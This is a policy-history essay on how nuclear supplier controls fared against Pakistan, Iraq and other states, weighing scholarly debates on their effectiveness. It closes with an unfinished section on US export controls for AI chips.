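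Khan later used contacts he had made while buying for Pakistan to sell enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks*. The retransfer rule in the London guidelines did not bind Pakistan, which had never bought an enrichment plant from a supplier. Khan confessed in early 2004 and said that no government official had authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him on 5 February, and the Arms Control Association noted that the pardon did not mention confiscating the millions of dollars he had earned.

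## Iraq: inspected sites and an uninspected programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted full-scope safeguards, the condition that Canada and later the United States wanted every buyer to meet. Through the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported no diversion. In 1991, after the war over Kuwait, inspectors with much wider powers discovered that Iraq had been building enrichment plants for years and had begun work on a bomb.

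### The French reactor and its fuel

Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* dates Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons to about 1971, when its leaders feared that Israel had a nuclear arsenal. Iraq already had a Soviet research reactor. In late 1974 it asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead offered a less suitable type, a research reactor for testing materials, along with a smaller reactor. The pair became known as Osirak. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

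The contract promised fuel enriched to 93% uranium-235, which is weapons grade. In the late 1970s French engineers developed a substitute called Caramel, enriched to about 7%, too low for direct use in a bomb. France tried to switch the contract to Caramel, but Iraq refused. Caramel was not yet on the market, so France kept to the original terms and delivered about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1980. The London guidelines did not forbid this, since suppliers were expected only to show "restraint" in exporting such material.

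Italy supplied laboratories for the same research centre, Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They included hot cells, which Iraq could have used to separate plutonium.

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger French reactor before it started operating. In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council condemned the raid as a "serious threat to the entire safeguards regime" (London Review of Books, 1991).

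### Could Osirak have supplied a bomb under inspection?

Gruemm, the head of IAEA safeguards, published a defence of his inspectors a few months after the raid. *Safeguards and Tamuz* considers two ways Iraq could have cheated, by taking the enriched fuel or by secretly using the reactor to make plutonium.

The fuel delivered by 1981 was about half a significant quantity, so diverting all of it would not have given Iraq a bomb. The agency planned two or three inspections a year while the stock stayed that small, and one every two weeks once Iraq had more than a significant quantity of fresh fuel. Taking enough fuel for a weapon would have left the reactor unable to run.

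To make plutonium, Iraq would have had to put 15 to 20 elements of natural or depleted uranium into the core and surround it with more. Gruemm thought that the best arrangement could yield one or two significant quantities a year. Others expected much less:

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg, or 10 kg with uranium packed around the core | 8 years, or about 10 months |
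| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French estimate | about 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli estimate | about 8 kg | 1 year |
| Gruemm, best arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how far Iraq would have rebuilt the core. Making the larger amounts of plutonium would have required the most conspicuous changes, and the core sat in a pool of clear water, where changes would have been visible. It would also have used several loads of fuel a year, all of which France had to supply. The US Congressional Research Service thought that, even if Iraq evaded every inspection, it would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead.

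Critics doubted the inspections themselves. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981) objects that the agency had to give notice and that only Soviet and Hungarian inspectors had visited Iraq since 1976. Iraq had also shown that it could interrupt inspections by keeping inspectors out for several months after an Iranian air raid in September 1980. When they returned in January, they checked the fuel at night, in some rooms by flashlight, and found that it was all there.

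Reiter replies that French technicians, as well as inspectors, could have noticed a diversion. The technicians worked at the site every day, and Iraq had agreed to admit them until 1989. Diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times. According to USC Dornsife, France had promised to shut the reactor down if it found signs of weapons work. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, once claimed that Iraq had expected to evade the cameras, but said in 2003 that it was "difficult to cheat using that reactor". Some former colleagues and inspectors dispute much of what he has said.

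Reiter's argument is the stronger one on plutonium. The fuel is harder to judge, because Iraq could have waited for more deliveries, left the NPT on three months' notice, and kept the weapons-grade uranium that France had openly supplied. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman raised the possibility of withdrawal after the raid. Caramel fuel would have prevented this. By early 1982 France insisted on it for any replacement reactor, but it may have done so because of the raid, or because François Mitterrand, elected president in May 1981, wanted stricter export rules.

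### Did the raid speed up the programme?

France never rebuilt the reactor. According to a British telegram of December 1981, summarised in *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), talks about extra safeguards were slow and the Iraqis were undecided about the site and the fuel. In 1985 Iraq secretly began designing its own heavy-water reactor, based on the same Canadian model as India's CIRUS, but the design never got beyond theoretical studies.

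Enrichment got far more money and staff. Three months after the raid Saddam Hussein, now president, brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist who had been in custody since 1979, and later put him in charge of the nuclear programme. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Albright (1997) reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Jafar later told inspectors Iraq could not have carried out the enrichment programme without the raid.

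Defenders of the raid answer that enrichment was a harder route than plutonium and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Reiter thinks this proves little, because Osirak would not have produced usable plutonium under inspection, and in 1991 Iraqi engineers had still not solved several weapon design problems that they would have faced with either material. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed but forced it to use slower methods.

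Iraq may already have had a weapons programme before the raid. Hamza says that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, and Albright reports that they were studying enrichment before June 1981. Iraqi scientists also had a motive to present their work as a response to Israel. The raid very likely gave the programme more money and urgency, but nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Osirak had remained intact.

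### Enrichment beyond the inspectors' reach

Iraq considered leaving the NPT after the raid. Jafar advised against it, telling Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them."

The scientists' first choice was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms and the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve into a separate collector. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and later declassified much of it. The method was slow and expensive, but according to Albright, Iraqi planners saw in 1981 that they could read about it in published literature, build the prototypes at home, and buy the main equipment without meeting export controls, because the equipment was not on any international list.

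In 1987 Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a plant at Al Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, meant to produce 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year. Iraqi builders started a copy at Ash Sharqat. Other groups tried gaseous diffusion and chemical enrichment, mainly to make low-enriched uranium that would raise the output of the two plants. A centrifuge project also began in 1987 at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad.

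Iraqi scientists did most of the development work at Tuwaitha, except for the work on centrifuges. According to Thome (1992), IAEA inspectors went there twice a year to examine the reactors and other plants that Iraq had declared. They did not enter the undeclared buildings nearby. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) points out that much of the secret work was under way in those buildings.

The IAEA had found no diversion at Iraq's declared sites, although Iraq had a large weapons programme. The finding covered only the material Iraq had declared. When inspectors checked that material again in May 1991, the highly enriched reactor fuel appeared intact. The secret plants were meant to use other uranium. Iraq bought uranium concentrate from Portugal and Niger and uranium dioxide from Brazil, and extracted more uranium from its own phosphate ore. Full-scope safeguards did not require inspection of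 ore or concentrate. Suppliers and Iraq had told the agency about a store of concentrate at Tuwaitha, but it would come under safeguards only once it was purified.

Once Iraq had purified uranium for enrichment, it had to declare the material, and it broke its safeguards agreement by keeping it secret. But routine inspections covered only the sites that Iraq had declared. Dillon and Baute, the IAEA officials who successively led the later inspections, accept in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that safeguards had failed there. They blame "a fundamental weakness of the system itself" rather than the way the agency's staff had applied it. Both were insiders, but the rules of INFCIRC/153 support their view.

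### Who supplied the equipment

Iraq fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and many governments preferred an Iraqi victory. The United States took Iraq off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 1982 and restored diplomatic relations in 1984. France and the Soviet Union sold Iraq weapons. Saudi Arabia offered to help pay for a new Osirak reactor, and Reiter writes that the KGB taught Iraqis how to disguise and disperse industrial plants.

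The centrifuge engineers also found their best contacts through the arms trade. In 1987 their group came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran military industry and dealt with German firms that supplied conventional arms and missile factories. One of these firms, H+H Metalform, made machines for shaping tubes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy used in both rockets and centrifuges. In 1988 the Iraqis asked H+H for help with centrifuges, and the firm put them in touch with German specialists.

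Bruno Stemmler, who worked for the centrifuge developer MAN, brought two secret assembly drawings to Baghdad that August and later handed over about 70 classified reports. Another specialist, Karl Heinz Schaab, supplied about 90 more and about 40 carbon-fibre rotors. Some of the papers described early machines of the Urenco consortium, whose designs A. Q. Khan had already taken to Pakistan.

Much of the rest looked like ordinary industrial trade. In 1989 about 20 Iraqis took courses in welding, piping and vacuum technology at the German company Interatom, which did not know their purpose. They also slipped into classified areas and copied the dimensions of centrifuge piping. German and British firms contracted to build clean rooms, and a Swiss firm agreed to make a machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors. Iraq obtained a Japanese high-speed camera and a German X-ray machine that were useful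 in bomb tests. Pakistan's buyers had also assembled a centrifuge plant from parts that were not on the trigger list.

Controls began to interfere late in the programme. The West German government grew suspicious, and Interatom cancelled a second round of courses planned for 1990. Tighter licensing kept Iraq from getting all the parts for 50 test centrifuges. A delayed German licence for one computer-controlled component held up the Swiss winding machine for months, and the UN embargo after the invasion of Kuwait then stopped the machine in Jordan. In Albright's view, only the embargo prevented Iraq from completing its set of machines for making centrifuges.

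Governments could have acted sooner. Dillon and Baute found that press reports from the late 1980s should have been enough to arouse suspicion. They presumed that intelligence agencies knew more but had not told the IAEA. Licensing officials probably had less reason to question an order from an Iraqi arms factory if their government wanted Iraq to hold out against Iran.

### What inspectors found from 1991

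The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up all its nuclear weapons work and to admit inspectors to any site they chose. Iraq first declared that it had nothing relevant. In June inspectors tried to enter an army barracks that other governments had identified from overhead photographs, and Iraqi officials delayed them while hiding enrichment equipment there. On 7 July Iraq admitted to several enrichment projects but said they were peaceful.

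In September inspectors on an unannounced visit in Baghdad found metal trunks full of technical reports. Iraqi officials seized the papers and returned most of them the next morning, but some inspectors had hidden documents in their clothes, including a progress report on Al Atheer, a plant for developing and producing nuclear weapons. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan, and Iraq hurried to release more documents before he could talk.

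Dillon and Baute put the cost of the programme at well over $3 billion. Albright estimates more than $1 billion for enrichment alone. Reiter's estimate is $10 billion, presumably because it includes more activities or relies on looser accounting. Inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 2,500 pieces of equipment and about 80 tonnes of maraging steel.

The centrifuge group had run only one good machine, with a capacity of about 2 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. Making 1 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 units, so one machine would have needed about a century. Iraq planned 1,000 machines, which would have made about 10 kg a year. Dillon and Baute considered about 20 kg enough for one weapon.

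Iraq's quickest route was through the fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, its leaders ordered scientists to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. The estimates of how far Iraq was from a weapon depend on which route they assume:

| Route | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| One device from inspected reactor fuel | Iraq's plan: early 1991; Albright: summer or end of 1991 at the earliest |
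| First 15 kg from Al Tarmiya | 1992 with low-enriched feed, which Iraq had failed to buy abroad; 1993 or later with natural uranium |
| Enough for one bomb from centrifuges | 1993 or 1994, according to Jafar |
| Enough for two bombs from centrifuges and electromagnetic separation | 1995, according to Albright |

A warhead small enough for an Iraqi missile would have taken longer, because the design nearing completion was about 120 cm across and the missile needed one of 70 to 80 cm. All these dates assume the engineers would have solved their remaining problems on time, although Al Tarmiya was already at least a year late. Without the war, Iraq might have had one crude device by about the end of 1991, but a regular supply of weapons was several years away.

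The emergency plan makes the old inspections harder to defend. The agency had accounted for the fuel correctly, but inspecting twice a year would have left Iraq nearly enough time between visits to carry out the plan. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the work, and the last of the fuel left for Russia in February 1994.

### The repairs

The discoveries in Iraq led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to resume work after thirteen years. In July 1992 the IAEA published revised supplier guidelines with a new second part for dual-use goods. This part listed items including maraging steel, carbon fibre, rotor-winding machines, and the frequency changers that Pakistan had bought as inverters. Suppliers agreed not to export such goods for nuclear explosives or uninspected nuclear plants, or where the risk of diversion was unacceptable. Unlike the trigger list, the dual-use list did not make IAEA inspection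 a condition of sale, which would have been impractical for machine tools, so officials still had to judge whether buyers were telling the truth.

This change addressed the failure to control components in both Pakistan and Iraq. It would have required a licensing decision for many of Iraq's orders. It could not have stopped Stemmler from carrying drawings to Baghdad, since the drawings were already secret.

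The suppliers also agreed in 1992 to sell trigger-list items only to countries with full-scope safeguards. They announced this condition separately, and the guidelines published that July still had the old paragraph 4, which called for safeguards only on the supplied item. Canada had sought such a condition since the 1970s, but France had blocked it.

The discovery of Iraq's programme helped produce the agreement, but the new condition would not have affected Iraq, because it had accepted full-scope safeguards long before it bought Osirak. The condition addressed the weakness in earlier controls that had let India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil buy under facility safeguards alone. The National Security Archive notes that the group later made an exception for India.

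The IAEA's Board approved the Additional Protocol in May 1997 to deal with undeclared plants. A government that adopts it must describe, in addition to its nuclear material, its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and factories that make centrifuge rotors. The government must also report its exports of trigger-list equipment, so the agency can compare sellers' reports with buyers' declarations.

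Inspectors may visit any place on a declared nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can also ask to take environmental samples elsewhere in the country. Enrichment leaves traces of uranium on nearby surfaces. Inspectors in Iraq had found that wiping a surface with a cloth and analysing the particles could reveal work even after staff had tried to clean up the traces.

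Baute argues that with this authority the agency would have kept Iraq from doing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. He is probably right about Tuwaitha, where inspectors would have been a short walk away. It is less certain that the authority would have helped at Rashdiya. From 1991 inspectors in Iraq had far stronger rights than the protocol gives, and they suspected the site, but did not establish until 1995 that it was the centre of the centrifuge work. Inspectors still need to know where to look, and often depend on other governments to tell them.

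The protocol is also voluntary. Dillon and Baute complained in June 2001 that governments had been slow to adopt it and slower still to bring it into force.

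## How much the controls achieved: evidence across countries

Whether supplier controls worked depends on what counts as success. A control can stop a sale, delay a weapons programme, make the programme more expensive or easier to detect, or help persuade a government to abandon it. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. France cancelled its supply of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, but Pakistan made weapons material in centrifuges instead.

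The table rates eight countries on each result. The ratings are judgements, and the delay ratings are the least certain because nobody knows how fast any programme would have moved if suppliers had sold freely.

| Country | Sale stopped | Programme delayed | Costlier or more visible | Programme abandoned | Main reason for the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Only after the test | Power reactors, not the bomb | Costlier power reactors | No | India had its plutonium before any supplier cut it off |
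| South Korea | Yes | Yes | More visible | Yes, under allied pressure | France and Canada cooperated with South Korea's protector |
| Taiwan | Yes, but Taipei ended the deal | Yes | More visible | Yes, under US pressure | American inspectors and an informant kept checking |
| Brazil | Centrifuges yes, nozzle plant no | Probably | Costlier | Yes, mostly for other reasons | The Navy built the centrifuges that Urenco would not sell |
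| Argentina | Fuel only | Little sign of it | Costlier but less visible | Yes, mostly for other reasons | The fuel cut-off gave it a reason to enrich in secret |
| South Africa | Fuel only | No | Slightly costlier | Yes, for other reasons | It announced its enrichment process years before the fuel cut-off |
| Pakistan | Reprocessing plant yes, most centrifuge parts no | Plutonium yes, uranium probably | Both | No | Most centrifuge parts were not on the trigger list |
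| Iraq | Rarely before 1990 | Slightly | Costlier | No; war and inspections ended it | Sellers treated most orders as ordinary industrial trade |

Suppliers were most successful at blocking sales of complete plants. France backed out of selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and neither country found another seller. Suppliers were least successful at ending programmes. Five of the eight governments gave theirs up, but outside pressure was the main reason only in South Korea and Taiwan, where American protection probably mattered more than any export rule.

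In Argentina the controls raised the cost of enriched fuel but moved enrichment into a plant that the government kept secret for five years. Herzog (2025) warns in *Atomic Backfires*, a volume edited with two colleagues, that policies meant to reduce nuclear dangers can make them worse. The American fuel cut-off to Argentina is plausibly an example.

### Could most countries build a centrifuge unaided?

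Supply controls depend on buyers being unable to make the critical equipment themselves. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this is no longer true of uranium enrichment. He thinks nearly all states could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters could control.

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 21 centrifuge programmes. He told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources. In his view, technology was once a real barrier but stopped being one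 during the 1970s and 1980s, the period when the suppliers were writing their rules.

Kemp's explanation is that the centrifuge stayed the same while ordinary engineering improved. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp describes a plant that could make enough uranium for one bomb a year. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. The American diffusion plant of the 1940s employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak.

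Kemp's figures also cast doubt on how much export controls slowed Pakistan. He estimates that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simple machines independently took two years on average. A simple, "subcritical" centrifuge stays below the speeds at which its rotor starts to bend and shake. A. Q. Khan's stolen design joined several rotor tubes with flexible bellows and had to pass safely through those speeds. Some of the delay therefore came from Khan's choice of machine. But the harder design also needed more foreign parts, which made it more exposed to export controls. The comparison may also be unfair to Pakistan, because those countries included Italy and Sweden, which had much stronger industries.

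Iraq is the most obvious problem for Kemp's argument. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a set of case studies, describes how the leaders of Iraq's centrifuge project realised early that Iraq could not make parts accurately enough for a modern Western centrifuge, and planned to get them abroad. Kemp could reply that they should have chosen a simpler machine. He also treats Libya, and possibly Iraq, as a different kind of failure, in which a government could not run a research programme well, and he accepts that technology controls can make this weakness worse.

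In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery summarises research on governments built around one leader. Except for military regimes, these governments seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they govern poorly. If so, controls may work best against some of the governments most likely to want a bomb.

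A country with one working centrifuge is also still far from having a bomb. Brazil did not announce successful enrichment until six years after its Navy completed its first machine, and Iraq's planned plant needed 1,000 machines. Building that many and keeping them running together takes industrial skill that a count of successful designs does not measure.

Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and help block other routes to a weapon, including plutonium. But he mainly recommends putting more effort into addressing the reasons governments want nuclear weapons. He argues that most countries that could build them have not done so because they face no serious threat, value their ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, or accept the norm against having them.

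### Can the sellers hold together?

Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, gives supply a much larger role. In her theory, a government that wants a bomb does best when many countries sell nuclear technology, because it can play them off against one another for lower prices, better equipment and looser inspection. A buyer that faces ten sellers and pits four against each other at a time can choose among 210 combinations:

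10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210

The number illustrates the logic better than the history, since there were few serious sellers of reprocessing plants in the 1970s.

Gheorghe argues that only great powers can end this competition, by organising the sellers into a cartel that restricts sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants and requires full-scope safeguards. The cartel is strongest when one great power dominates, but it can also work when two are fairly mild rivals. It is weakest when several great powers compete intensely, because each may leave enforcement to the others or block a rule that might harm its own security.

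To test the theory, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She used sources in eight languages, documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. She then compared the market with the number of new nuclear-weapon states:

| Period | Great powers | Controls on the market | New nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|---|
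| 1945–1974 | Two, with intense rivalry | Weak | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, with milder rivalry | Strong | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | Very strong | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

The pattern fits her theory, but the numbers are small. Excluding the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the bomb before a nuclear market existed, five countries acquired it in the 25 years from 1950 to 1974, or 2 per decade. Two more did so in the 16 years from 1975 to 1990, or 1.25 per decade. One more case in the later period would have raised that rate to about 1.9.

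Gheorghe's evidence on trade is stronger. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975, and the few that went ahead carried strict safeguards. But she counts only complete facilities. Pakistan and Iraq assembled their centrifuge projects largely from components, so her data omit the trade that did most to defeat the London guidelines.

She also counts twelve countries that, between 1975 and 1980, were seeking a bomb or had, or wanted, the ability to build one quickly. She thinks many of them would have succeeded without the Nuclear Suppliers Group. To support this, she examines India, South Korea and Romania in detail.

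Romania began playing Western sellers off against each other in the mid-1960s. Canada offered it power reactors on such generous terms that the head of Canada's reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?" In 1978 a French firm sold Romania hot cells at a lower price and with less intrusive inspection than an American competitor had offered. Romania then stopped buying Western nuclear technology, mainly because it feared full-scope safeguards. Its scientists used the hot cells to extract some plutonium in 1985, but its nuclear programme became purely civilian after its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, fell in 1989.

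Gheorghe credits the cartel with stopping Romania, and it probably did keep Romania from buying a larger plant. But a cartel member supplied the hot cells in the same year the cartel published its guidelines, and the project ended after a revolution. South Korea is even weaker evidence that the cartel's rules worked, because allied pressure stopped a sale that the London guidelines would have allowed.

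Her dates are also open to question. She describes 1975 to 1990 as a period of milder rivalry, but Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the United States then eased its pressure on Pakistan. This supports her claim that rivalry weakens controls, but it makes it harder to treat the whole period as one of cooperation.

Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers two other explanations for the decline in proliferation. The NPT, regional nuclear-weapon-free zones and other agreements grew stronger, which could have reduced proliferation whatever the balance of power. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which technologies were too dangerous to share. Restraint based on that lesson would be more likely to outlast American dominance than a cartel that depends on it. Early notes that nobody had yet been able to test Gheorghe's prediction for a world of several great powers,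 and thought it would be ten to twenty years before anyone could.

Gheorghe saw signs of trouble among suppliers by 2019. China, Russia and the United States could not agree on admitting India and Pakistan to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Saudi Arabia was seeking reactors and enrichment technology from competing sellers. Her book *Market of Doom* develops this warning. According to the publisher, China, India and Israel benefited from early competition among suppliers, while latecomers such as Brazil and Iraq ran into "a coordinated wall of supplier discipline". That seems overstated for these two countries. West Germany sold Brazil an enrichment plant despite American objections, and Iraq bought centrifuge equipment from European firms until 1990.

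### Civil aid, sensitive aid and bad designs

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether nuclear trade leads to weapons by analysing more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries which received civil help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire nuclear weapons, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds.

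Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Among countries that did seek them, those with power programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. These findings at first seem to contradict the evidence above.

Miller accepts that power programmes make it technically easier to build a bomb, but he thinks they also create political obstacles. Regular purchases from foreign firms, visible reactors and inspections help intelligence agencies discover a parallel weapons programme. A country that depends on foreign fuel and parts also has more to lose from sanctions.

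Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include civil aid such as India's CIRUS, a research reactor that generated no electricity, while Miller looks at countries that were running or building power reactors. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign many cooperation agreements, so some of Fuhrmann's correlation may arise because ambition led to aid, rather than the reverse. And because only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, Miller could easily miss a modest effect on success.

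Miller attributes the weak link he found largely to governments that feared proliferation and acted against it, and he calls the old prediction partly a "self-defeating prophecy". His finding therefore does not mean that suppliers could have dropped their conditions.

Researchers disagree about why governments sell sensitive technology, a narrower category. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, finds that a supplier's strategic position matters most and finds no support for economic motives. Gheorghe assumes that sellers mainly want market share. China's help to Pakistan fits Kroenig's account better, while West Germany's sale to Brazil fits Gheorghe's. If Kroenig is right about most cases, shared rules against undercutting would fail to address many of these transfers, because a government helping a friend against a shared enemy is not competing for the order.

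Kroenig's wider research also finds that countries that receive sensitive assistance are more likely to get the bomb. Montgomery is more sceptical. Using Kroenig's data, he counts at least fourteen such transfers between 1958 and 2002 and says their success was limited. Blueprints do not contain what he calls tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers learn by doing the work. A recipient also needs suitable industry, competent management and a strong enough motive to finish.

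His main example is Khan's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a design that Urenco had abandoned. Khan's customers all struggled with the same awkward machine, and because they needed similar parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for. In 2003 the United States and its partners intercepted a ship, the *BBC China*, after tracking its cargo of centrifuge parts from the factory.

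Montgomery's evidence suggests that poor foreign help can slow a weak nuclear programme and expose it. His broader claim, that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a non-proliferation success, goes too far. Pakistan produced weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges, and North Korea chose a better Pakistani design and learned to make the parts itself. Montgomery accepts that this probably enlarged North Korea's stockpile, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium.

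This creates a problem for suppliers. Others can detect a buyer that shops abroad through its orders, its shipments and salesmen who talk. If refusals lead the buyer to build a simple centrifuge at home instead, it may work faster than Pakistan did, and Kemp warns that such a plant would be extremely hard to detect.

### The programmes that never started

All these studies face a selection problem. Researchers mostly count programmes that went far enough for someone to notice. A government that considered building a bomb but dropped the idea because nobody would sell it a reprocessing plant may have left only a memorandum in a closed archive.

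Studying only visible nuclear programmes can understate the effect of supplier controls. Suppose ten governments want a bomb, and eight of them would succeed in an open market. Controls discourage six of the ten before they build anything, and three of the other four succeed. The controls have kept five governments from getting a bomb, but a historian who studies only the four visible programmes will find a success rate of 75% and may conclude that controls hardly matter.

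Kemp's evidence is open to this error because he studied countries that had centrifuge programmes. The table of eight countries has the same weakness. It covers governments that tried hard enough to leave a record, so it probably understates how often controls discouraged governments from trying.

Controls should not get credit for every country without nuclear weapons. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored nuclear weapons but lacked a clear reason to go further. Several had advanced nuclear industries, and Japan, Switzerland, Sweden and West Germany joined the suppliers' group themselves, so foreign suppliers' refusals to export are unlikely to explain their restraint.

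The number of countries that tried to get nuclear weapons is itself uncertain. In her article, Gheorghe counts 24 that had sought a bomb or the ability to build one quickly by 2014, while the description of her book gives more than 30 that sought the bomb. Ten countries succeeded, and that success rate can look high or low depending on which governments a researcher includes.

### What delay is worth

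Many officials expected supplier controls to do no more than delay a country's bomb. Beyond the years without a bomb, delay is valuable only if something else may change in the meantime, such as the country's government, its enemies or its willingness to bargain.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the chance in any year that the government gives up its programme for some other reason, and *d* the number of years that controls add. The chance that it gives up during the added time is:

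1 − (1 − *p*)^*d*

If a government has a 5% chance each year of deciding not to build the bomb, a five-year delay gives about a 23% chance that it will decide against it in that time. If the annual chance is 1%, the same delay gives about 5%. The annual percentages are invented, and real chances would change from year to year, but suppliers gain much more from delaying a government that is more likely to change its mind.

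Brazil and Argentina had such governments. Montgomery thinks neither had a clear motive to go beyond limited pursuit of a weapon, and in the 1980s civilians replaced the generals in both countries. Any delay that controls caused in Brazil gave its civilian government more time to act before the armed forces had a bomb.

The added time achieved much less in Pakistan. Pakistan still feared India, American pressure weakened after 1979, and Pakistani engineers used the time to learn to make what they could no longer buy. In Iraq, by contrast, a licensing delay of months helped because the UN embargo began before the rotor-winding machine arrived. But the embargo came about because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which no export official could have planned for.

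### When supplier controls worked best

The country histories and the wider studies point to six conditions. None guaranteed success, and several usually had to hold together.

- The item was a complete plant that few countries could supply. Gheorghe's data show the sharpest fall in sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants, while Pakistan and Iraq could still find many sellers of ordinary components.
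- All the likely sellers refused. South Korea could not replace the French plant, but India got fuel for Tarapur from France after the American cut-off, and Argentina ordered a West German reactor without accepting full-scope safeguards.
- They refused before the buyer could manage alone. India already had plutonium from CIRUS when Canada broke off cooperation, and Pakistani engineers learned to copy inverters after the first British shipment. If Kemp is right, this condition has become much harder to meet for simple centrifuges.
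- The buyer's purchases gave early warning, and governments acted on it. This happened in South Korea, whereas Britain acted too late on Pakistan's first inverter order.
- The buyer had something else to lose, and the supplier was willing to withhold it. South Korea needed an American loan and American protection. Pakistan needed American aid too, but during the Afghan war Washington kept paying. Miller's argument about the cost of sanctions applies only where the threat is believable.
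- The buyer's reasons for wanting a bomb were weak or already fading. West Germany's demand for full-scope safeguards in 1990 pushed Brazil and Argentina in a direction they had already chosen.

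## US export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

AI chips come from even fewer sellers than reprocessing plants did in the 1970s. The Californian company Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers want, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them using machines that only a few Dutch, Japanese and American firms can build. Judging by the nuclear record, having so few suppliers puts a supplier state in a strong position to refuse a sale. The United States has used this position since October 2022 to keep the fastest chips from China. But it has revised its rules several times on which chips are too fast to sell, and Chinese companies now rent chips abroad that they cannot import.

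### How a chip comes under control

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of dual-use items that need an export licence. Entry 3A090 describes AI chips, mainly by their speed, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. An exporter whose chip fits the description applies to BIS, which decides with other agencies under a published review policy. A "presumption of denial" means that BIS will probably refuse the licence, a "presumption of approval" means that it will probably grant it, and "case-by-case review" means that neither outcome is presumed.

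BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2023) set a presumption of denial for chip exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same presumption applies to any company that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is, so it covers chips delivered to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

BIS explained that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and that the chips also support surveillance. The chip controls have a broader aim than those of the nuclear suppliers, who wanted to prevent the making of one product, nuclear explosives. The same AI chips can train a model for weapons designers and later train one for an online shop.

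Many Nvidia chips never pass through the United States. BIS still claims authority over them under its foreign direct product rule, because their makers use American technology, software or equipment. A company that ships such a chip from Taiwan to Malaysia has to follow US law much as if the chip had left from California.

### Working out a chip's speed

The rules measure speed as total processing performance (TPP):

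TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

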